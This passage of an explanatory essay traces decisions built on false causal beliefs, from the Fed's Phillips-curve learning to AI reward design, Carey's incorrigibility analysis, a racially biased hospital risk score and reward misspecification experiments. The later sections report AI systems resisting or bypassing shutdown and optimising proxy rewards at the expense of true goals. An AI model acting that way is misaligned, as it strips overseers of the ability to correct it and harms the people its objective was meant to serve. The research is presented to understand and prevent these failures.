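A short experiment would mislead the government. If it cuts inflation to zero while people still expect 5%, the true equation gives unemployment of 5 − (0 − 5) = 10%. The false equation also predicts 10%, so a government that gave up at this point would be more convinced of the false equation than before. The experiment works only if it lasts until expectations have adjusted, and until then unemployment is high and the policy looks like a failure.

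The government could also vary its announced inflation widely for many years. Suppose accidental surprises have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points and announced inflation has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated effect of inflation on unemployment is then −0.3² / (2² + 0.3²), or about −0.02 instead of −1. A government that believed this estimate would choose inflation of roughly 0.1%, which is very close to the best policy.

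The government would have overcorrected slightly, though, by concluding that even surprise inflation has no effect on unemployment. Once it settles at low inflation, the only variation in the data again comes from accidental surprises. A government that gives most weight to recent years will soon estimate a slope near −1 and be tempted to inflate again.

A government can also run this experiment by accident. Sargent and Söderström describe one that suspects the economy is changing and so discounts old data. A chance run of shocks can weaken the correlation between inflation and unemployment in its recent data, which leads it to cut inflation. They offer this as a possible explanation of the fall in US inflation under Volcker. If they are right, the Fed improved its policy without ever learning the correct theory, so the improvement had no secure basis.

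### What the Fed may have believed

Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004), in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, tested whether mistaken beliefs could account for actual US inflation. In their model, unemployment depends only on surprise inflation, but the Fed leaves out expectations and predicts unemployment from current and past inflation and past unemployment. The Fed believes that the coefficients in its equation drift. Each month it revises its estimates of them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, and then chooses the inflation that it believes will best keep inflation near 2% and unemployment near 1% over time.

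Nobody can observe what the Fed believed each month, so the economists worked backwards from actual inflation. They took the Fed's starting beliefs from data for 1948 to 1959. Then they applied a Bayesian simulation method to monthly data from 1960 to 2003 to jointly estimate the true equation, how uncertain the Fed was at the start, and how fast it thought the economy was changing. They looked for values that would make the inflation rate the Fed considered best match actual inflation.

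Sargent and colleagues estimate that a series of shocks in the early 1970s led the Fed to think that inflation strongly reduced unemployment. Throughout that decade, it thought that holding inflation at 2% would put many people out of work. In the early 1980s, the job losses it expected from 2% inflation fell almost to zero, and inflation came down. Sargent and colleagues also calculated that, with the same shocks, the US would have avoided much of the inflation of the 1970s if the Fed's beliefs had stayed fixed as they were in January 1964. If they had stayed fixed as they were in December 1973, inflation would have remained around 10% to the end of the period.

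The model's forecasts of inflation one month ahead were typically off by 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for the better of two standard statistical models. This accuracy is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the Fed's beliefs to fit inflation. When they estimated the drift from the Fed's unemployment equation alone, without requiring the beliefs to explain policy, the perceived trade-off nearly vanished. A Fed with those beliefs would not have produced either of the inflation peaks of the 1970s.

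Some outside evidence supports the idea that the Fed reacted strongly to recent data. Sargent and colleagues read transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings and found that views shifted, and other researchers documented large changes in the Fed's economic model between 1996 and 2003. Neither source can show that officials in 1973 held the particular beliefs the method assigns to them.

The estimates also give little support to the permanent trap in the worked example. In the 2004 draft, Sargent and colleagues calculated that a Fed that had finished learning would settle at 2.24% inflation, compared with the best rate of 2%. In their account, the damage happened well before the Fed reached any equilibrium, because it kept revising a wrong model in response to each new shock.

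Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (2005) gives a rival account. The policymakers in his model also learn as they go and choose the best policy given their current beliefs, but they initially underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation (how slowly it fades after a shock). They therefore stimulate an economy that has no spare workers and expect the resulting inflation to fade by itself.

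These errors can also make inflation look hard to reduce. Suppose the natural rate is 6%, the Fed thinks it is 4.5%, and unemployment is 5.5%. The Fed believes unemployment is a point above the natural rate, so it expects inflation to fall. Unemployment is actually half a point below the natural rate, so inflation rises. The Fed may conclude that unemployment hardly affects inflation, and that reducing inflation would take a very deep recession.

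The two accounts differ on whether experience would have corrected the Fed. In Primiceri's model, policymakers have an equation of the right form with the wrong numbers, so more data gradually bring them to the truth and inflation ends up low. Sargent and colleagues assume the equation itself is misspecified, so no amount of data can turn it into the true one. Both models fit the history of inflation reasonably well, so that history doesn't show which is right. Sargent and colleagues accept the economist Christopher Sims's criticism that nobody had measured how much confidence each explanation deserves.

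### Why favouring the right model may not be enough

A central bank may delay changing policy even after it has largely changed its mind. In *The conquest of U.S. inflation*, Cogley and Sargent (2005) imagine a bank that considers three versions of the Phillips curve. In Samuelson and Solow's version, higher inflation lowers unemployment permanently. In a version by Solow and James Tobin, the effect is temporary. In Lucas's version, inflation that people foresee doesn't lower unemployment. The bank starts in 1960 with 98% confidence in the permanent trade-off, the only version that existed then, and 1% in each of the others.

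By the early 1970s the data have made the bank almost certain of Lucas's version, under which the best policy is low inflation at once. Yet the policy that minimises the bank's expected losses still keeps inflation high throughout the decade, because the other two versions, though they now seem unlikely, predict that cutting inflation immediately would be a disaster.

In the worked example, suppose the bank is 95% sure of the true equation, under which a cut from 5% inflation to zero lowers the sum of squares from 50 to 25. It gives the remaining 5% to a second equation, under which the cut would bring 25% unemployment, about the US rate at the worst of the Great Depression, and a sum of 625. The expected sum after a cut is 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 625 = 55. Keeping inflation at 5% gives 50 under either equation, so the bank doesn't cut. It will cut only when the probability it assigns to the second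 equation falls below about 4.2%.

The prediction of disaster arose because inflation and unemployment hardly moved together any more by the mid-1970s. The two older versions explain inflation by unemployment, so the bank took this to mean that even long spells of unemployment would barely lower inflation. Lucas's version explains unemployment by inflation, so the same fact implied that cutting inflation would raise unemployment only slightly. Newer data then made the predictions less severe, and by the mid-1980s low inflation had become the recommended policy.

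Cogley and Sargent don't claim to know which version is true. They also assume that the bank never considers what it could learn by experimenting. A bank that valued that information might have started with a small, well-advertised cut.

### Robust control as a remedy

Economists and engineers use robust control to help decision-makers who doubt their own models. The decision-maker considers a set of plausible models and chooses the policy whose worst result across the set is the least bad. Lars Peter Hansen and Sargent did much to bring the method into economics. It seems to suit a designer who fears that a causal assumption is false.

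Robust control would have prolonged the delay in the example above. The worst result of cutting inflation is 625 and the worst result of staying put is 50, so a bank using this method would stay put. It would do so even if it were 99.9% sure of the true equation, because this simple form of robust control doesn't use probabilities.

The method does no better with the false belief U = 10 − π, even when the set also contains the true equation. Once people expect the chosen inflation, the true equation gives a sum of 25 + π², and the false one gives (10 − π)² + π². Below 5% inflation, the false equation gives the worse result, which improves as inflation rises to 5%. Above 5%, the true equation gives the worse result, which worsens as inflation rises. The worst case is therefore least bad at 5% inflation, the policy the government was already following.

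At 5% inflation both equations also predict 5% unemployment, so the cautious government never gets evidence about which is right. A government that thinks the two equations equally likely and minimises the average of the two sums chooses 3.3% inflation instead. After people's expectations have adjusted, the true equation predicts 5% unemployment and the false one 6.7%, so the government can soon tell them apart, even though it didn't set out to experiment.

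The outcome of robust control depends on which models are in the set. If the bank also included a model in which tolerated inflation climbs to 30%, the worst result of not making the cut would be at least 900, and the method would recommend the cut. Hansen and Sargent restrict the set to models that would be hard to tell from the best one with the available data. That restriction might have removed the pessimistic models of the early 1970s, which the data had nearly ruled out, but it can't remove a self-confirming model, because such a model fits the data as well as the true one does.

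A designer could instead change the objective. A government told to minimise π² alone would choose zero inflation whatever it believed about unemployment, so the false belief would do no harm. This is an argument for the inflation targets that many countries have adopted, though an odd one, because it recommends leaving out something people care about. It works only if the designer is right that steady inflation can't lower unemployment. Otherwise, the central bank will ignore unemployment it could have prevented.

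### When no available model fits

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the wrong model matches the data exactly, which real models rarely do. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a more general idea, the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which an agent acts optimally according to whichever of its models best fits the data its own actions generate. It is named partly after Robert Berk, a statistician who showed in 1966 that when every model under consideration is wrong, Bayesian beliefs settle on those closest to the truth.

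Esponda and Pouzo measure closeness by a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let Q(o | a) be the true probability of outcome o after action a, and let Q_θ(o | a) be the probability according to model θ. The misfit of θ when the agent takes action a is

K(a, θ) = Σ Q(o | a) × log [Q(o | a) / Q_θ(o | a)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero if the model gives the correct probabilities and positive otherwise. In the simplest case, an action a\* and a model θ\* form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if no model the agent allows has a smaller misfit at a\*, and a\* is the best action according to θ\*. If the misfit is zero, the equilibrium is also self-confirming.

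Suppose the government is certain that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points, so it adjusts only the constant c in U = c − 2π, where U is unemployment and π is inflation. If unemployment averages 5%, the best-fitting c is 5 plus twice the average inflation. The government's best policy under this model is to set inflation at 0.4 × c. Both conditions hold only when c is 25 and inflation is 10%.

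This time there is evidence of a mistake. When inflation comes in 0.3 points above expectations, the government predicts unemployment of 4.4% and sees 4.7%. It makes a similar error after every surprise, but it will change only c, and no other value of c would do better on average. Someone who tested the slope would find the problem quickly, but more data of the same kind won't help a government that never questions the slope. Researchers have since extended this result to AI systems.

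### The slow response to inflation in 2021

After the pandemic, US inflation rose to its highest rate since the early 1980s, and the Fed waited more than a year before it raised interest rates. Sargent and Noah Williams proposed an explanation in a 2025 paper, which QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* describes and partly reproduces. They build an artificial Fed that re-estimates its model every quarter and sets the interest rate that seems best. By 2020 its estimates implied that inflation faded quickly after a shock, and that lowering inflation by slowing the economy would put many people out of work. It also overestimated the economy's spare capacity, and together these estimates made waiting look sensible.

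Officials have stated such beliefs themselves. Janet Yellen, a former Fed chair, said in 2019 that inflation had become "much less persistent" and that the Phillips curve had flattened very significantly since the 1960s.

Sargent and Williams suggest that the Fed's own success had produced these beliefs. They prove that, in a standard model of the economy, inflation appears less persistent in the data the more strongly the central bank responds to it. Under some further conditions, inflation also appears less sensitive to the state of the economy. A good thermostat has the same effect. It makes the heating burn more gas on cold days to keep the room at 21°C, so anyone who looked only at the records would find no link between gas and warmth. If the Fed took these patterns for facts about the economy, it would think it could safely respond less, although the patterns existed only because it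 had responded strongly.

In QuantEcon's reproduction, the artificial Fed's recommended interest rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate from 1991 to 2025. Some of that correlation is built in, since each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and the artificial Fed's objective penalizes large changes. A more informative comparison is with an artificial Fed that still held its beliefs from 2000, which would have raised rates well above 4% before the real Fed had moved at all.

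Both calculations turn off the artificial Fed's learning during 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data were so extreme. This is a reasonable statistical precaution, but it also means that the artificial Fed's beliefs could not have changed during the surge. Sargent and Williams describe their model of the Fed's beliefs as purely descriptive, and they acknowledge a competing explanation in which the government's budget policy caused the Fed's delay.

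If their account is right, the delay also unintentionally tested a policy that the Fed normally never follows. For the first time in decades, the Fed had let high inflation continue without responding promptly, which produced data on that policy. When the simulated Fed starts learning again in 2022, its estimate of how long inflation lasts jumps back towards the level of the 1970s.

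## Treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant, 2016–2018

An AI system can have an accurate model of the world and an objective that rests on its designer's false belief, whereas the governments in the economists' models had sensible goals and a wrong picture of the economy. If the system treats its objective as final, it has no reason to look for what the designer wanted. To address this, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked between 2016 and 2018 on making the system uncertain, first about what people want and then about what they meant by the rewards they had written down.

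### A game in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which stands for any AI system. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior probability for each reward function the human might have and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does. Both players know the prior probabilities and the transition model.

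In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, a robot that sees two staples acts as if θ were 1/6, the middle of that range. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixture, so the robot makes staples.

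Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In this game, the human has a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that expects her to take the best immediate option will infer from two staples only that θ is below a half, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach also beat expert demonstrations on every measure.

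Solving such games took a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the human act rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should build machines that converge on the right purpose instead of putting a specific purpose into them. Most designers still write reward functions, though, so the group next asked how a system should interpret them.

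### The formula for inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer called Alice whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, wants it to keep off the grass, and writes a reward function for those conditions. Later the robot encounters lava. Alice made no deliberate judgement about lava when she wrote the reward function, but a robot that takes the function literally will act as though she had.

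The researchers treat the written reward as an observation about the true one. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that optimising it in the training setting scores well on the true reward:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

The left side is the probability that the designer writes the proxy w̃ when her true reward is w\* and the training setting is M̃. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of a path, such as the number of dirt squares on it. Here ξ is a path and φ(ξ) lists its feature counts. Multiplying each count by its true weight and adding the results gives w\*·φ(ξ), the path's true score. The term π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that the robot takes path ξ when it optimises the proxy in the training setting, and E averages the true score using those probabilities.

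The number β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best proxy more reliably.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward w, once the robot has seen the proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, and φ̃ is the vector of average feature counts for the paths that the proxy produces in training. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a reward function that gave every path a high score would seem to be a good explanation of whatever proxy she wrote.

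Computing Z(w) exactly requires planning a route for every possible proxy, so the researchers approximated it in two ways. In the first, they used a random sample of proxies. In the second, they treated the proxy's training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, then applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Why the robot goes round the lava

Suppose the training map has a route of six dirt squares and a shorter one of four grass squares. Alice could write a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. Set β to 1, and let the robot start with four equally likely candidates for her true reward:

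| Candidate | Dirt square | Grass square | Lava square | Chance she would write this proxy | Probability after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores lava | −1 | −2 | 0 | 88% | 33% |
| Penalises lava | −1 | −2 | −20 | 88% | 33% |
| Rewards lava | −1 | −2 | +20 | 88% | 33% |
| Prefers grass | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Under each of the first three candidates, the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8, so the probability that Alice would choose the dirt proxy is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 88%. Her choice nearly rules out the candidate that prefers grass. It doesn't distinguish between the other three, because they score lava differently and the training map had none.

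On a new map, the direct route crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and the detour crosses eight dirt squares. The detour scores −8 under all three remaining candidates. The direct route scores −3, −23 or +17, which averages −3. A robot that maximises the average score therefore drives through the lava, as it would if it took literally a proxy that gives lava no weight. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −23 and −8, and takes the detour.

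So the inference only identifies what the robot doesn't know, and the planner has to make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would also lead the robot to avoid an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold.

### The 2017 experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with target, grass, dirt and lava squares. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify each type of terrain, and the proxy reward gave no reliable information about lava. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test maps, one sensor's readings for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. A robot using inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

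A harder version gave the robot 50 numerical readings for each square and no label for lava. The researchers either fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, or trained a classifier on those three types and based the reward on its output.

They then counted how many runs touched lava. Robots using inverse reward design touched it less often than robots that took the proxy literally, and the results with raw readings were close to those of the simple version. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which could only label lava as one of its three existing types and sometimes labeled it as the target.

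Caution also worked better when the planner looked for the worst reward at each step than over the whole path. The robot works from a limited sample of candidate rewards. In the step-by-step version, each dangerous terrain needs to be penalised by at least one candidate in that sample, but no single candidate has to penalise them all.

These experiments are good evidence that the method handles terrain that a designer left out, but they reveal little about the mistakes designers actually make, because the researchers either picked the proxy themselves or drew it at random. The researchers planned to run studies with human designers later.

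### When the designer misjudged the training setting

The method would have helped the engineer in the office, whose belief about the valve was true when she wrote the reward. With the boiler running, an open valve always meant a warm room, so the reward she wrote was equally consistent with wanting the valve open and wanting the room warm. After the landlord installed the heat pump, a cautious controller would have opened the valve and run the heat pump to satisfy both possible goals. This works only if the candidate rewards include one for warmth and the controller knows what heats the room.

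Now suppose the heat pump was there from the start and she mistakenly believed the valve heated the room. The controller uses an accurate plan of the pipework as M̃. A day on which she gets what she wants is worth 5 points, any other day is worth 0, and β is 1. She could write a proxy for the valve or one for the heat pump, and she writes the one for the valve.

If she wanted warmth, the valve proxy would score 0 in the real office and the heat-pump proxy 5, so a designer who understood the office would choose the valve proxy with probability 1 / (1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. If she wanted an open valve, she would choose the valve proxy 99.3% of the time. Even a controller that initially assigned a 99% probability to her wanting warmth would, given that she chose the valve proxy, assign a 60% probability to her wanting an open valve.

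At 60%, a cautious controller might still do both. But if the engineer writes the same reward for a second office of the same kind, the probability rises to 99.6%. About four times in five, a sample of 50 candidate rewards would then include none that values warmth. In those cases, the controller would calculate no benefit from running the heat pump, and the room would stay cold.

The formula accounts for designers' mistakes but treats them as random and independent, so making the same mistake twice looks like strong evidence of intent. Both of the engineer's rewards rest on the same false belief. A higher β makes the inference worse, because the system then assigns a lower probability to her choice being a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic errors to later work.

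In principle, the controller could use the world as the engineer imagined it for M̃, because the definition makes M̃ the setting in which the designer believes the system will work. In her imagined office, the valve heats the room, so the two explanations are tied again and the controller's caution can work as intended. But the controller would need to know what she falsely believed, and a colleague who knew that could have told her. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) later addressed this gap with a proof and tests.

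The tie between candidate goals is hard to break by watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes a proof that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a second candidate, then seeing a person take such an action can't make the system certain of the true goal, even if it assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important, but the choice of question matters. If the controller asks the engineer whether she wants the valve open, she will say yes without revealing why. To learn her purpose, the controller could ask whether she would still want the valve open if the room stayed cold.

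### Carey's objection

The Berkeley group also hoped that uncertainty about the goal would make a system accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 6 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.2 − 3 = 1.2. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 4.2. The researchers prove that waiting for a rational human never lowers the robot's expected value, and raises it if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They warn that an overconfident system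 would be hard to correct, and they leave the effects of wrong models to future work.

Carey (2018) examined those effects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. An incorrigible system resists correction by the people in charge of it, and CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Carey's game, a human gives orders and the system decides whether to follow them. A safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she gets either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54.

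The faulty system prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so nothing it could learn from her orders would change its choice. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty system expects at least 2 from carrying on.

Carey then tries some repairs. If programmers force the system to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it ignores her. She gets 1 from a sound system and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will bypass the point where she could stop it if it can find a way around. Giving the system a reward of 100 for shutting down makes the sound systems shut down too, so she gets nothing. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the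 system would otherwise have expected, tiny differences decide the result. The system accepts shutdown if the detour lowers its reward by 0.01 and avoids shutdown if the detour raises it by 0.01.

Carey's numbers come from a sign error in the reward function, but he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. For example, if the prior gives θ = 1 zero probability, that probability stays at zero however often the human objects, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. The system remains certain that the risky action is worth 2.

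The off-switch theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the system's beliefs about the reward are right given what it has seen. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button precisely for cases where such assurances have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, so that it would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors.

### Replies to Carey

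The Berkeley group had already studied some kinds of wrong model. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated systems that infer what people want from their orders but consider too few or too many features of each action. A system with missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. A system with irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than always obeying, so they advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

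They also proposed a test in which the system obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its own inference would have led it to follow each one. If its inference often disagrees with the orders, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. Carey replies that the test fails if the system can't tell two actions apart. Suppose a human always chooses the better of two actions, but the system records both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, but when it chooses for itself, it performs the worse one.

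The engineer's false belief would pass this test too, because she orders the valve open every morning and the theory that she wants it open predicts every order. The same problem arises in the self-confirming equilibrium, where the government's wrong equation fitted all its data.

Others disputed how much Carey's result counts against the approach. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*), a 2020 research agenda, cites it as showing that systems may still resist correction if designers specify the uncertainty badly. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one of the post's contributors writes that, as far as they know, the game's inventors never believed it solved Carey's case. They add that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

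The post itself changes other assumptions by letting the game run for many rounds, allowing the human to make mistakes, and attaching a penalty to feedback. Each change can lead the system to ignore a shutdown order or act without asking. In most of these cases, the system pauses or waits for more information, which would still prevent the worst outcomes.

The reply about faulty implementation is fair for a sign error, which a programmer could find by checking the code, but it is less convincing for a designer's false belief. Even if the inference were coded correctly, the office controller would reach its wrong conclusion, because the assumption that its designer understood the office is false.

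Nayebi's later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, comes closer to Carey's recommendation. It separates deference to people from the task reward and gives deference priority. This could make a system easier to stop even when its task reward is wrong. But an engineer who believes in the valve may turn off the heat pump, and an obedient controller will then leave the room at 12°C.

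## Objectives that assumed the wrong link in hospitals and simulations, 2019–2022

Inverse reward design needs a system that can reason about what its designer meant. Most working software optimises the target it has, so people have to find any false assumptions behind that target themselves. In 2019, researchers found one in a tool that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Around the same time, AI researchers were deliberately building wrong objectives to see when they did harm, and drawing diagrams to identify such objectives.

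### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, and health systems rely on commercial risk scores to choose patients for them. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people a year.

Ideally, a score would rank patients by how much the programme would help them, but estimating that effect is hard. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then used the next year's medical costs, which insurers already record, as a proxy for need. This added a second causal assumption, that greater need produces greater spending.

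Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested the second assumption in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full study in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The researchers had the inputs, outputs and training target of a widely used score, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and included 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white. All of them had insurance.

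The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

To look for bias, the researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score:

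E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

Black and white patients with the same score had nearly equal average costs in the following year. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were in worse health. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions that year, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

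The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health, because illness leads to spending only when patients get treatment. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in a patient who gets all the care he needs, and $1,600 in one who misses a fifth of it. If the first patient has four conditions and the second has five, both cost $8,000 a year, and a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score.

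In the hospital's data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and patients' distrust of the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

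Better cost predictions would not have reduced the bias, and the industry's usual test, which measured how well scores predicted cost, could not have revealed it. The Society of Actuaries used this test to evaluate ten of the most widely used scores. The developers were in a similar position to the government with the wrong Phillips curve, whose forecasts were accurate for everything it checked.

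### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new scores on the same kind of data, each with a different target. One predicted total costs, one predicted costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, which better care might avoid, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients whom each score placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
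| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, to 26.7%, and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The study's best-known result comes from a simulation, in which removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. These swaps used patients' actual health in the year that the score has to predict, so I think 26.7% is closer to what a hospital could achieve.

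Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within the same score groups would have made it 26.9%.

Even a hospital that cared only about saving money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. The researchers accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but they point out that these programmes don't lower costs across the board. The programmes prevent crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. A developer who defends cost as a target because the programme exists partly to save money therefore hasn't shown that the complaint is only about the hospital's aims, with no false belief involved.

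Counting chronic conditions can understate need, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients also missed diagnoses, the real gap was wider than the measured one. Measuring need better would still not test the first assumption, that the neediest patients benefit most.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

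### What has happened to such scores since

The study did not name the product. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its Impact Pro software, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

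Other developers began to run the same comparison. Milliman (2020), which sells risk models, tested two of its own for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and found no indication of racial bias by the study's definition. Milliman was testing its own products, but it did compare patients' health as well as their scores. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

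Researchers have also looked for ways to find a distorted target with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity and tests it on the three targets from the 2019 study. With data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could identify which target produced the least bias, though someone still has to propose the alternative targets. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* reports that researchers set fairer spending targets for Medicare's payments to health plans without losing overall predictive performance.

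Regulation followed in May 2024, when the US health department issued a rule against discrimination by tools that support clinical decisions. Health systems had to comply by May 2025. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, warn that political uncertainty about enforcement makes it hard for hospitals to plan. STAT News reported in *As deadline looms, health systems rush to ensure clinical algorithms don't discriminate* (2025) that, four months before the deadline, it was unclear how health systems would check their tools.

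It is also hard to find out which tools are in use. The California Health Care Foundation found no consistent inventory in California of clinical algorithms that openly use race. A cost-based score that leaves race out would be even harder to spot.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used simulations to compare the harm done by weaker and stronger AI systems. They wrote nine proxy rewards and paired each with a true reward, which they used only to judge the result. A hospital can't run this kind of experiment, because it can't put the same patients through both a weak score and a strong one.

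Their four environments were road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane and shoots enemies. They sorted the proxies into three kinds:

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
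- Scope: the proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters, such as speed near a junction instead of on the whole road.

The researchers mainly varied capability by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. As a check, they also trained some systems for longer, let them choose more precise actions, or gave them better information. In the COVID simulation, better information meant increased random testing of the population.

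As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the only one with a scope error. In four of these five cases, three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. The researchers called these changes phase transitions.

The count depends on how the researchers varied capability. One Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, and using larger networks with it did not lower the true reward. But when the researchers trained a system on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

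### How stopping a car raises the average speed

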